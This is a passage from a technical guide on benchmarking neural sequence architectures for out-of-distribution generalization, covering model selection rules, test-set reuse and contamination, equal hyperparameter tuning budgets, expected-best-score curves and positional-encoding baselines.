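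SCAN's original length test needed new cutoffs because it also tests new combinations. Its 22-action limit excludes every command like "walk around left thrice" from training, and about 80% of the test commands contain that pattern.

Csordás and colleagues traced the transformer's stopping problem to its absolute positional encoding. They replaced it with a relative one, kept the end token, and gave the model no information about the correct output length. The table shows median exact-match accuracy over five runs, in percent. The LSTM results come from Newman and colleagues.

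| Longest training output | LSTM | Standard transformer, absolute | Standard transformer, relative | Recurrent-depth, absolute | Recurrent-depth, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 24 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| 25 | 26 | 19 | 31 | 14 | 71 |
| 26 | 61 | 29 | 61 | 21 | 100 |
| 27 | 72 | 30 | 100 | 26 | 100 |
| 28 | 64 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 60 | 24 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
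| 32 | 67 | 36 | 94 | 35 | 100 |
| 33 | 45 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 36 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 | 85 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The LSTM scores higher than the absolute-encoding transformer at every cutoff, which on its own would suggest that recurrence generalizes better to longer outputs. With relative encoding, the standard transformer is slightly ahead of the LSTM up to 25, level with it at 26 and far ahead from 27 on. The LSTM and the transformers come from different papers with different tuning, so the table doesn't establish which architecture is better. It does show that the result can depend on the positional encoding, which many comparisons leave unstated. The low scores up to a cutoff of 24 or 25 have a different cause. Some command patterns are missing or rare in training, and even relative encoding doesn't make up for that.

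At the cutoff of 26, all four transformer variants had 100% ID validation accuracy, so choosing among them by ID accuracy would have meant choosing at random. Their mean OOD accuracies were 30%, 72%, 21% and 100%, in the table's order. The runs behind the 72% mean varied widely, which is why the median in the table differs, at 61%.

### Comparing the selection rules

The fullest comparison of selection rules comes from image classification. In domain generalization, a model trains on several versions of a task, called domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object, and is tested on an unseen domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) criticizes papers for using different selection rules or not stating any. It introduces a common testbed, DomainBed, with nine training algorithms, seven datasets and three selection rules.

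One rule, ID validation, picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Another holds out each training domain in turn, trains on the others, and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, which serves as a validation score under shift. The last rule, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection, picks the model using data from the test domain itself. They do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, but they report its results with restrictions. They allowed each algorithm 20 evaluations on the test domain, one per configuration, and used only the final checkpoint.

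They drew 20 random configurations for every algorithm and test domain and repeated the study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The baseline was ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimizes the average error. No algorithm beat the baseline's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the selection rules. The baseline also beat the best published results on four datasets, although a larger network and stronger data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) probably account for much of that improvement.

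Results for the algorithm invariant risk minimization (IRM) show how a claimed gain can depend on the selection rule. "Invariant Risk Minimization" introduced both the algorithm and Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between color and label changes from domain to domain. Accuracy on that dataset was as follows.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
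| ID validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Held-out training domains | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has an advantage of almost 12 points only when its settare chosen using the test domain. Good settings for IRM exist, but neither of the legitimate selection rules led to them. A new sequence architecture could easily be in the same position, and a paper that tuned it on the OOD test set would report a similar advantage as a gain from the architecture.

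The DomainBed results are also a reason for caution about shifted validation. For ordinary training, average accuracy over the seven datasets was 67.0% with ID validation and 63.8% with validation on held-out domains. About four fifths of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, an unusual dataset, and shifted validation was only slightly worse on the other six.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result for new combinations of image attributes, such as a known shape at an unfamiliar size. Across more than 3,600 trained models, checkpoints chosen by ID validation fell 9.26 points short of the best test accuracy reached during training, and those chosen by OOD validation fell 9.97 points short. The OOD validation set held only one combination of attributes, which is probably too narrow a sample of the shift. These gaps suggest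 that neither rule works well, though the best score over a whole run is an inflated standard. ID accuracy also failed to distinguish many of the finished networks. On one dataset of simple shapes, almost all conventional networks scored 100% in distribution and 0% on the OOD test.

Despite Csordás and colleagues' finding, ID validation can sometimes be the better choice. It is useless when every candidate scores 100%, but when ID scores differ, it at least screens out models that never learned the task. A badly built shifted set can be worse for selecting models.

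*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) tries to get more out of ID data by discarding checkpoints whose ID accuracy falls below a threshold and ranking the rest by reliability. It follows an earlier rule that picks the model with the lowest calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Confidence can keep changing after accuracy reaches its ceiling, so such a rule could in principle distinguish between models with the same accuracy. But calibration often worsens when the data shift, so good ID calibration is weak evidence of how a model will behave on other data.

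Many experimenters avoid checkpoint selection by training for a fixed number of steps and keeping the final checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this as a default, based on a comparison of ways to pick checkpoints of language models trained on mathematics problems. More validation data improved the selection, but it remained unresolved whether any selected checkpoint beat the final one. Scoring a checkpoint on the same items used to select it overstated the gain. Experimenters who keep the final checkpoint still have to choose the number of steps. On PCFG, stopping at 25 passes would have lowered the standard transformer's score by about 15 points. The number should be large enough that OOD accuracy has levelled off for both architectures, and checking that requires shifted validation data.

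### Validation data from the test distribution

Researchers using COGS have mostly made their own OOD validation data from part of the test distribution. *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* (2021) holds out 3,000 OOD examples for tuning. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) tunes on a small sample, then retrains the chosen configuration from scratch with new seeds so that a lucky seed from tuning cannot inflate the final score. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) follows Csordás and colleagues in keeping the final checkpoint on COGS, but picks between two learning rates using a sample of the test set.

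None of these models trained on the sampled items, but the samples cover the same 21 types of generalization as the test set, so the chosen settings suit those types in particular. Keysers and colleagues objected to this practice, even though their own dataset, CFQ, includes a validation set with the test set's distribution. They argue that tuning on such a set measures whether an architecture can be made to generalize in one particular way, while tuning on a random split measures how a model handles a shift it was not tuned for. They therefore tuned their baselines on a random split and kept those settings fixed for every OOD test.

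A score that depends on tuning with test-distribution data is reasonable to report, but it is better labelled as an upper bound and shown next to a score from a selection rule that never used such data. Only the second score supports the usual claim for a new architecture, that its structure makes it generalize without being told how the test will differ. If the new architecture wins under both rules, the choice of rule matters little. If it wins only under the upper bound, the result resembles IRM's on Colored MNIST, where good settings exist but the experimenter needed the test distribution to find them.

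### A milder shift for validation and a harder one for testing

As a compromise, Csordás and colleagues propose that future datasets have validation and test sets both in and out of distribution, with the OOD test set harder than the OOD validation set. This is easy to arrange for length. A parity benchmark could use strings of up to 40 bits for training, 41 to 60 for validation and 61 to 500 for testing. For other kinds of generalization, where difficulty can't be raised by changing something as simple as length, they suggest developing models on some datasets and testing them on others that pose the same problem.

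*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) uses a variant for yes-or-no questions about stories in which people move between rooms. An earlier study had found a single ID validation set unreliable, so this paper's validation set combines the harder examples from the training distribution with a manageable part of the test distribution. The two parts are scored separately so that model selection accounts for how much accuracy drops between them. Results were generally somewhat worse in cross-validation, which reduced the validation share at each difficulty level from 40% of the data to 20%. This is probably partly because the smaller validation set gave noisier estimates. Keysers and colleagues' objection also applies in a weaker form, since the validation set includes examples from the test distribution.

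The compromise assumes that models which do well on the mild shift also do well on the hard one. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) reports results that allow a rough check. Goo, Yun and Jung trained four versions of a recurrent model with attention to compute running sums modulo 5 on sequences of length 1 to 40, then tested them on longer sequences. The table gives mean accuracy over seven seeds, where guessing scores 20%.

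| Version | Length 40 | Length 80 | Length 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attention windows only | 98.8% | 69.2% | 33.3% |
| Wide attention window over states, top layer | 99.1% | 74.8% | 29.8% |
| Attention over memory updates, top layer | 99.2% | 70.8% | 30.7% |
| The same, with part of its training signal blocked | 99.0% | 65.3% | 33.0% |

Using length 80 as the validation set would select the version with the wide window, which has the lowest mean at length 160. The standard deviations at length 160 are around 15 points, so the order there is mostly noise, but this also means the length-80 results were no usable guide to length 160.

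Validating on shifted data also favors models suited to that kind of shift. For example, a transformer might solve parity by counting the 1s and looking the count up in a table. If validation uses lengths 41 to 60, selection will favor settings that extend the table to 60, even though the benchmark is meant to test whether the model has learned to flip its answer at each 1. Accuracy on longer strings is also weak evidence about whether the model tolerates a change in how often 1s occur. An architecture designed with length in mind will benefit more from length-based selection than its rival will.

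A wide gap between the validation and test lengths reduces the problem, since a table that reaches 60 doesn't help at 500. The benchmark should also test at least one kind of shift that is absent from the validation data, such as a change in the frequency of 1s when the validation set changes only length. If an architecture wins on length but loses its advantage on this other shift, the selection probably contributed to its win.

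### What repeated use does to a test set

Even careful researchers look at test scores more than once, and a benchmark that lasts for years gets thousands of looks. Suppose researchers fix $k$ models before seeing any scores and test them all on the same $n$ independent items. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality, combined with a sum over the models) implies that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every measured accuracy lies within

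$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. With COGS's 21,000 test items, 1,000 models and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.6 percentage points. Reuse of this kind does little damage, because $k$ enters only through a logarithm.

The bound fails when earlier scores influence later models. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test with 1,000 items, reverses all the answers in any set that scores below 50%, and combines the 100 sets by majority vote. The vote will score about 60% on this test set but about 50% on any new one. Each score gives a little information about the correct answers to this test, and the vote combines that information. Researchers who keep the changes that raised the test score and drop the others do the same thing more slowly, without meaning to. Trying more configurations also raises the best score by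 luck, which the next section covers.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to limit overfitting to held-out data that is used repeatedly. The analyst never sees the held-out data and sends each question to a procedure that compares the answers on the training and held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the procedure returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, which it can do only a limited number of times. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention this kind of noise as an alternative to their limit of 20 queries.

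The method does not transfer directly to OOD tests, where training and test accuracy almost always differ, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. A shifted validation set with the test set's distribution could replace the training data in the comparison, but publishing that set would reveal the shift.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence on how much harm test-set reuse does in practice. The researchers collected a new test set for ImageNet, a photograph-classification benchmark that had been reused for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. However, the models largely kept their order, and gains on the old test set corresponded to even larger gains on the new one, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Recht and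 colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting.

This evidence is reassuring about reusing a test set, but a faithful attempt to rebuild one changed scores by more than most architectural gains, so scores from two versions of a benchmark can't be compared directly. ImageNet is also an ID test, and reuse carries a further risk on an OOD benchmark. Repeated use can reveal individual answers and, gradually, which shift the test contains, and researchers can then design for that shift. Drawing new items from the same generator fixes overfitting to the old items but doesn't stop researchers from designing for the shift.

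### Keeping the test set fixed

A test set stored as files is easy to keep fixed, but if the benchmark uses a generator, its designers should record the code version, the seed and every parameter, including the distribution of lengths. They should also store a fingerprint of the output, which is a short code computed from the data that changes if any item changes, because a software library update can change the random numbers a seed produces. Goo and colleagues do most of this. They record separate seeds for their validation and test generators, give every model the same 1,024 test sequences at each length, and verify the sequences by fingerprint. Their main results come from the final checkpoint, and they never use OOD scores to select a model. As a check, they also report results from the checkpoint with the lowest ID validation loss, and they note that the choice of checkpoint can change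 the order of the means.

Part of the test set should stay hidden, with a third party running the submitted models, as the ARC Prize Foundation did for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Hiding the seed isn't enough for synthetic data, because anyone with the public generator can produce millions of items from the same distribution and tune on them. The designers should also keep some of the generator's parameters secret, such as the longest length or the frequency of a symbol, but publish the rule that determines the right answers.

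A hidden test set also needs a limit on submissions per architecture. If the limit were per paper, a team could get extra submissions by splitting its work across several papers. DomainBed's limit of 20 is one workable choice. Rounding the returned scores to the nearest point reduces how much each submission reveals about the test set. Submitters should fix their checkpoint and settings before they receive the score.

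Designers will sometimes have to change the test set anyway, and each change needs a date, a reason and a new version number. Without version numbers, scores from different test sets can look comparable. For example, Lake and Baroni's 20.8% and the 100% of Csordás and colleagues' recurrent-depth transformer are both scores on a SCAN "length split", but Lake and Baroni used a cutoff of 22 and the 100% comes from a split with a cutoff of 26. On the original split, the newer model's median is 20%.

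Repairs need their own rule, because people tend to look for faulty items where a favored model failed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no items have wrong labels, and each of two models gives the true answer on a different 10 of them. If the designers of one model check only the items where their model was marked wrong and the other was marked right, they will find the 10 corrections that raise their model's score and miss the 10 that raise the rival's. The audit should cover all items, or a random sample, and the auditors should not see any model's outputs. For algorithmic tasks, a second, independently written solver can do most of the checking. After a repair, the maintainers should rescore every model on the new version and keep the old scores available.

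### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Experimenters can check for it when they train models from scratch. In length generalization, exact copies are impossible in the OOD test, because every test string is longer than any training string, but they can occur in the matching ID test. Only 1,024 bit strings have length 10, so a model trained on many thousands of length-10 samples has seen every ID test string of that length, and its score there measures memory as much as learning.

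Training and test data can also overlap in subtler ways. The usual version of Rotated MNIST, another DomainBed dataset, rotates the same 1,000 digits by a different angle for each domain, so every test image is a rotated copy of a training image. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this a leak of test data and gave each domain its own digits. A sequence benchmark would have the same problem if its test set reused the training sentences with one word replaced.

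Pretrained models make the problem much harder. SCAN and COGS have been public for years, and a language model trained on a large crawl of the web may have been trained on the test items and their answers. Even if it wasn't, nobody can state how the test differs from everything in its training data. A combination of words that is absent from the fine-tuning set may appear in the pretraining data, and then the test is no longer OOD in the sense used here. Where the pretraining text is available, searching it for exact copies won't find paraphrases. Generating new items after the model's training ended rules out copies of those items, and replacing the vocabulary with invented words makes familiar combinations less helpful. But neither step hides the benchmark's rules, which papers about it describe in full.

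The cleanest way to compare architectures is to train both models from scratch on the benchmark's own data. If the claim concerns pretrained models, both architectures should be pretrained on the same text so that they share any contamination. The contamination may still help one more than the other, since one may memorize more.

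## Equal tuning and a strong transformer baseline

Even with a hidden test set and a strict selection rule, an experimenter can favor one architecture by trying more settings for it. People who design a model adjust it many times, but they may run the transformer baseline only once, with settings from an older paper. The tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the compute used, to find good settings for an architecture. A configuration is one choice of hyperparameters, which are the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers.

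### Why the larger search tends to win

Suppose two architectures are equally good, and so are all their configurations. Measured accuracy still varies by chance, say in a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of $n$ trials then lies, on average, $5c_n$ points above 60%, where

$$c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

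Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$. The integral averages $x$ over the cases in which one of the $n$ draws equals $x$ and the other $n-1$ fall below it. It gives $c_5 \approx 1.16$ and $c_{50} \approx 2.25$. An experimenter who tries 5 configurations of the transformer and 50 of the rival should therefore expect best scores of about 65.8% and 71.2%, a gap of 5.4 points even though there is no real difference between the models.

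The recurrent models that Goo, Yun and Jung tested at four times their training length had standard deviations of around 15 points, which would widen the gap between the same two budgets to about 16 points. The normal distribution is only a rough guide, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and on some OOD tasks a model either learns the general rule or misses it entirely. If the model learns the rule in 5% of runs, a search of 5 runs has a 23% chance of including a success, and a search of 50 runs has a 92% chance.

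Retraining the winning configuration with new seeds removes much of the luck from its score. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) did this for recurrent networks after long automated searches, one of which took about 1,500 trials. The best validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. If all 1,500 configurations had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best score more than three standard deviations better than average, so presumably most configurations were too poor to win by luck.

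But when configurations differ in quality, a larger search also finds better ones. The resulting gain remains after retraining, but it comes from the search rather than the architecture.

### Expected-best-score curves

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. One random search is enough to estimate the whole curve. Let $\hat F(v)$ be the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, and $\hat F(v^-)$ the share that scored less than $v$. The best of $n$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them are, so the estimate is

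$$\hat E_n = \sum_v v\,\big[\hat F(v)^n - \hat F(v^-)^n\big]$$

The bracketed term is the estimated probability that the best score equals $v$. The formula requires independent trials from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to hand tuning or to automated searches that use earlier results to pick the next configuration.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that this estimate is too low on average for $n > 1$ whenever scores vary. It in effect draws the $n$ trials with replacement, so it can count the same trial twice. They correct it by averaging the best score over every set of $n$ different trials. With $N$ trials in total and $V_{(j)}$ the $j$-th lowest score, this gives

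$$\hat U_n = \sum_{j=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, V_{(j)}$$

Suppose four trials of a transformer score 60, 62, 64 and 66, and four trials of a rival score 30, 40, 50 and 80.

| Trials $n$ | Transformer, $\hat E_n$ | Rival, $\hat E_n$ | Transformer, $\hat U_n$ | Rival, $\hat U_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 65.5 | 72.5 |
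| 4 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

The curves cross between two and three trials, so the transformer is the better choice with two trials and the rival is better with three or more. Any claim that one is better therefore needs to state the tuning budget. The right-hand end of the curves matters most for a claim about inductive bias, because it comes closest to comparing the architectures at their best settings. If either curve is still rising there, as the rival's is here, further search could change the ranking.

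Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing in a sentiment task with 50 random trials per model. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and a convolutional network did better with larger budgets.

The bias in $\hat E_n$ is worst for architectures whose scores vary a lot. In the invented example, it lowers the rival's four-trial value by 10 points and the transformer's by less than one. Tang and colleagues simulated searches based on real tuning results for an LSTM and a simple feed-forward network. The LSTM was harder to tune but better in the end. With 25 trials, the biased estimate wrongly put the feed-forward network ahead for $n$ from 20 to 25.

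Small samples make either formula unreliable. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials from the same tuning data. The LSTM never beat the feed-forward network in one sample, but did in the other. The right-hand end of a curve is uncertain because it depends on few trials. For example, the median best score of 10 trials is the score that only $1 - 0.5^{1/10}$, or 6.7%, of single trials exceed. Its estimate from a 50-trial search therefore depends on the top three or four results.

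Curves therefore need error bands. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed trials, works badly. In Tang and colleagues' simulations with 50 trials, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 70% of the time by $n = 20$. Lourie and colleagues instead bound the distribution of single-trial scores and raise those bounds to the power $n$, which gives a valid band for the whole curve. They tentatively suggest calling the evidence strong if the two bands are separate over a nontrivial part of the curve, and fair if each band excludes the other's central estimate.

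An OOD benchmark that selects models by ID accuracy also needs a different curve, because plotting the best OOD accuracy would amount to selecting on the test set. The experimenter can sort the trials by ID accuracy, keep the weights in $\hat U_n$, and replace $V_{(j)}$ with the OOD accuracy of the $j$-th trial in that order. The curve then estimates the OOD accuracy of the model that a search of $n$ trials would select, and it can fall as $n$ grows.

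### Setting an equal budget

A tuning budget is equal if the experimenter gives both architectures the same number of trials or the same total compute, states a suitable search range for each in advance, uses the same rule to select each one's final configuration, and reports every trial.

Comparing models at equal numbers of trials can give different results from comparing them at equal compute. If one training run of a recurrent model takes three times as much compute as one run of the transformer, 60 transformer trials use as much compute as 20 recurrent ones. Lourie and colleagues recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial when models differ in size. Dodge and colleagues plotted three ways of representing words against training time and found that each was preferable at some budget: simple word vectors below 2 hours, a frozen pretrained model between about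 6 hours and a day, and a fine-tuned pretrained model at longer budgets such as 10 days. For a claim about generalization, equal trials are the better main comparison, since slow training is a separate drawback. The same results can be plotted against both number of trials and compute without further training.

Giving both architectures identical search ranges can be unfair. Suppose an experimenter tries learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and one architecture trains well only within a threefold window somewhere in that range. If the window is equally likely to lie anywhere on the logarithmic scale, the chance that it contains one of the three values is about 48%. With five values spaced evenly on that scale, the chance is 95%. If the other architecture trains well across a tenfold window, either grid will include a learning rate that works for it. The three-value grid therefore puts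 the more sensitive architecture at a disadvantage, regardless of how well it generalizes.

Narrow ranges can also hide earlier tuning. In one of Melis and colleagues' LSTM searches, most settings came close to the best result if they fell within ranges centered on the best values and about 15–25% as wide as the full ones. Results quickly got worse with wider ranges. Suppose good settings occupy a fifth of the range for each of two hyperparameters, or 4% of all combinations. A 20-trial search over the full ranges has a 56% chance of finding one, while a search over ranges already narrowed to that region finds one on the first trial. Pilot runs used to narrow a range should therefore count toward the tuning budget.

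Extra hyperparameters also make a search harder. A grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters has $5^6 = 15{,}625$ configurations, and a seventh multiplies that by five. (Melis and colleagues put the six-hyperparameter grid at nearly 8,000, which matches $6^5 = 7{,}776$.) Melis and colleagues want papers to identify models that add many hyperparameters or work only in narrow hyperparameter ranges.

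Reporting every trial means including runs that crashed or diverged, because leaving them out makes an unstable architecture look easy to tune. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference, and none reported everything the team recommends. They also estimated how much computation went into published results. In one case the baselines seemed to get too little, and in another the authors had probably used about 18 days of GPU time without reporting it.

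### Whether equal trials favor the familiar architecture

Twenty tuning trials may benefit a transformer more than they benefit a new recurrent model. Researchers have trained transformers since 2017 and know which learning rates, initial weights and warmup schedules tend to work, so a transformer search starts near good settings. For example, when Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, keeping the default number of passes through the data worked slightly better than tuning that number with equal compute, though they call the evidence weak.

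Default settings don't always carry over to a new task, however. Melis and colleagues trained one-layer LSTMs on one text collection, WikiText-2, using settings tuned on another, Penn Treebank. At 24 million parameters, test perplexity was 76.3, compared with 65.9 when they tuned the settings on WikiText-2. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) The best-known transformer defaults come from language modeling and may also work poorly on bit strings. The designers of a new model also have an advantage, because they learned which settings work well while developing it.

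The objection is strongest for small budgets. If the experimenter keeps searching until both curves are flat, a head start changes how soon each curve rises but should have little effect on where it ends. If that takes too much compute, the experimenter can still report that the rival's curve was rising when the search stopped. Whether the head start is unfair also depends on the claim. Well-known defaults are a real advantage of transformers for someone choosing a model to train next week, but they confound claims about which rule an architecture tends to learn.

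### What retuning did to earlier results

Melis and colleagues compared the 1997 LSTM with two newer recurrent designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and a cell found by automated architecture search (NAS). They gave all three the same parameter budgets and tuned them with the same automated tuner. The table shows test perplexity on Penn Treebank. The published column gives the best earlier result for a model of 24 to 28 million parameters.

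| Architecture | Published | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The LSTM ranked last in the published results but first after retuning. Even with 10 million parameters, it beat the larger published models. Melis and colleagues consider a difference of 1.0 reliable in this setup, so the LSTM's lead over both rivals is probably real, but they mainly take the results across three datasets as evidence that the designs are closely matched. Retuning helped the RHN much less than the LSTM. They can't rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but they think it more likely that the RHN's designers had already tuned it more thoroughly, as almost inevitably happens when people develop a model.

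Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reached a similar result for changes to the transformer itself. They tested more than 40 published modifications in one codebase with one training recipe, on a model of about 220 million parameters, and most brought no improvement. A shared recipe, unlike equal tuning, tests whether a modification helps when added to an existing setup with no other changes. A modification that needs a different learning rate would fail that test even if it were better when tuned.

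*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the comparison with 20 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters, again with a shared recipe, and measures how much scores vary between seeds. If all 20 modifications were useless, independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 64% chance of making at least one appear to help. The paper therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Only two modifications passed, and one of them diverged at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, always between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Different settings might have prevented the divergence, but runs with a shared recipe can't show whether they would have.

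These studies show that gains in published comparisons can come entirely from tuning, and the risk is greater with OOD scores because they vary more. None of the studies measures how often OOD gains disappear after retuning, because they are all in-distribution comparisons or tests of language models on ordinary tasks.

### When poor tuning hurts the rival

Poor tuning of the competing model can also make the transformer look too good. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 4, b 7, c 2" and must answer 7 when it next sees "b". Recurrent models had a reputation for doing badly on this task. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found that modern recurrent models are very sensitive to the learning rate, and transformers much less so. Earlier comparisons that tried only a few learning rates may therefore have underestimated the recurrent models.

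Tuning can't remove every difference between architectures. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) study a related task in which a model reads $N$ symbols, then a position, and must return the symbol at that position. They prove that a recurrent model with $m$ state units of $p$ bits each needs $m \ge N/p$. With 16-bit units and 4,096 symbols, that means at least 256 units, whatever the learning rate. A one-layer transformer can do the task with a width that grows only with $\log N$. So if a recurrent model fails at recall, the experimenter should vary both the learning rate and the state size. A failure that persists at every learning rate but disappears with a larger state probably comes from limited state capacity.

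Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* that systematic direct comparisons among recurrent models of this kind are still limited. In their benchmark, ordinary attention remained ahead on tasks that need extended memory, which they attribute to attention's memory growing with the sequence. This agrees with the proof and suggests that better tuning will narrow the recall gap but not close it at every length.

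### Positional encoding as part of the baseline

A transformer with a carefully tuned learning rate can still be a weak baseline. On SCAN, replacing the absolute positional encoding with a relative one was enough to make a failing transformer succeed at most length cutoffs. Positional encodings differ in how they treat positions beyond those in training.

- **No encoding.** A causal mask still gives a model some information about position. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets weight $1/j$ at position $j$, so a later layer can in principle recover $j$. The signal fades with length, since $1/200$ and $1/201$ are almost equal.
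- **Rotary.** The model rotates the vectors it compares by angles proportional to their positions, so the score depends on the tokens' content and on the distance between them. Longer strings contain distances that never occurred in training.
- **ALiBi.** The model replaces the attention score $s_{ij}$ with $s_{ij} - m(j-i)$, where $m$ is a fixed slope for each head. With $m = 0.5$, moving a token 10 places further back multiplies its weight relative to the others by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. The penalty works at any distance but favors recent tokens.
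- **Randomized positions.** During training, a four-token string might get the positions 17, 88, 203 and 410, drawn in order from a range longer than any test string. Large position numbers are then familiar at test time. Ruoss and colleagues (2023) introduced this method and reported better length generalization on algorithmic tasks. It requires an upper limit on the test length, so it uses some knowledge of the shift.

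Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023) found that, on reasoning and mathematical tasks, transformers with no positional encoding generalized to longer inputs better than those with the common explicit encodings. Newer results make it hard to defend no encoding as the standard baseline, even though this finding might suggest it.

Altabaa and colleagues crossed nine positional encodings with three model sizes, from 2 layers of width 64 to 8 layers of width 256. They trained each of the 27 combinations on inputs of size 8 to 32, with five seeds. To pass a task, a model had to exceed 90% accuracy (rescaled so that guessing scores zero on most tasks) at every tested size up to 256. No encoding worked for every task. Sinusoidal encodings generalized when the model had to return the symbol at a requested position among the first 20. Relative encodings succeeded when the model had to return the symbol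 that followed the last occurrence of the current one, a task that 5 of the 27 combinations passed. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, the only success was a medium-sized model with no encoding and a start marker, and only one of its five seeds passed. No combination passed parity.

These results describe what the best of many transformers can do. Altabaa and colleagues choose the best combination and seed by OOD performance. This suits their question of whether any transformer generalizes, but it makes the scores an upper bound for a benchmark. The bracket result is one success in 135 runs. A rival model with the same success rate would have only a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, so comparing its five runs with this result would be meaningless. They also used a single learning rate of 0.001 and did not include randomized positions, so better tuning might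 eliminate some of the failures.

### A plain, a modern and a task-adapted baseline

No single transformer is strongest on every task, so a benchmark should include three versions of the standard transformer, each with its own tuning budget equal to the rival model's.

| Baseline | Design | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The 2017 design with sinusoidal encoding | The rival beats the transformer that many older papers used |
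| Modern | Rotary encoding and the layer design of current language models | The rival improves on what people would use by default today |
| Task-adapted | Encoding, depth and width chosen for the task on shifted validation data | The rival's structure provides something that simpler changes to a transformer do not |

The plain baseline is mainly useful for comparing new results with old ones. Beating it is weak evidence for a new architecture, but failing to beat it by much is informative, as when an untuned transformer nearly matched the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Beating the modern baseline supports a practical claim, but on a test of length generalization, the new architecture may win only because the baseline's rotary encoding generalizes badly on that task.

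Most researchers who propose a new architecture want to claim that its recurrence, stack or hierarchy is responsible for better generalization, and that claim requires a comparison with the task-adapted baseline. They should test that baseline with at least the four encodings above and a relative encoding like the one that worked on SCAN. A budget of 60 trials, split evenly among five encodings, leaves 12 for each. Researchers can accept that, or they can run a few trials of each encoding first and use the rest on the best two, as long as the early trials count toward the 60.

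The rival model must get the same opportunity to adapt as the transformer. If the transformer's search can use shifted validation data to choose an encoding, the rival's search can use the same data to choose its state size or gates. A rival designed for the task is already partly adapted to it, so its closest counterpart is the task-adapted transformer. If the rival beats the modern baseline but only ties with the task-adapted transformer, its structure may still be a convenient way to get the right bias, but it is not the only way.

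## Matching parameters and compute

Two equally tuned models can still differ in size or in compute per input, and either difference could explain a gap in OOD accuracy. Experimenters usually match the models on one measure of size or compute. However, recurrence, weight sharing and attention each change how size relates to compute, so models that match on one measure usually differ on others.

### Quantities an experimenter can match

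| Quantity | What it counts | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | All learned numbers, with or without the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) | How often the model uses each one |
| Training operations | Additions and multiplications in the whole training run | How the run divides them between model size and data |
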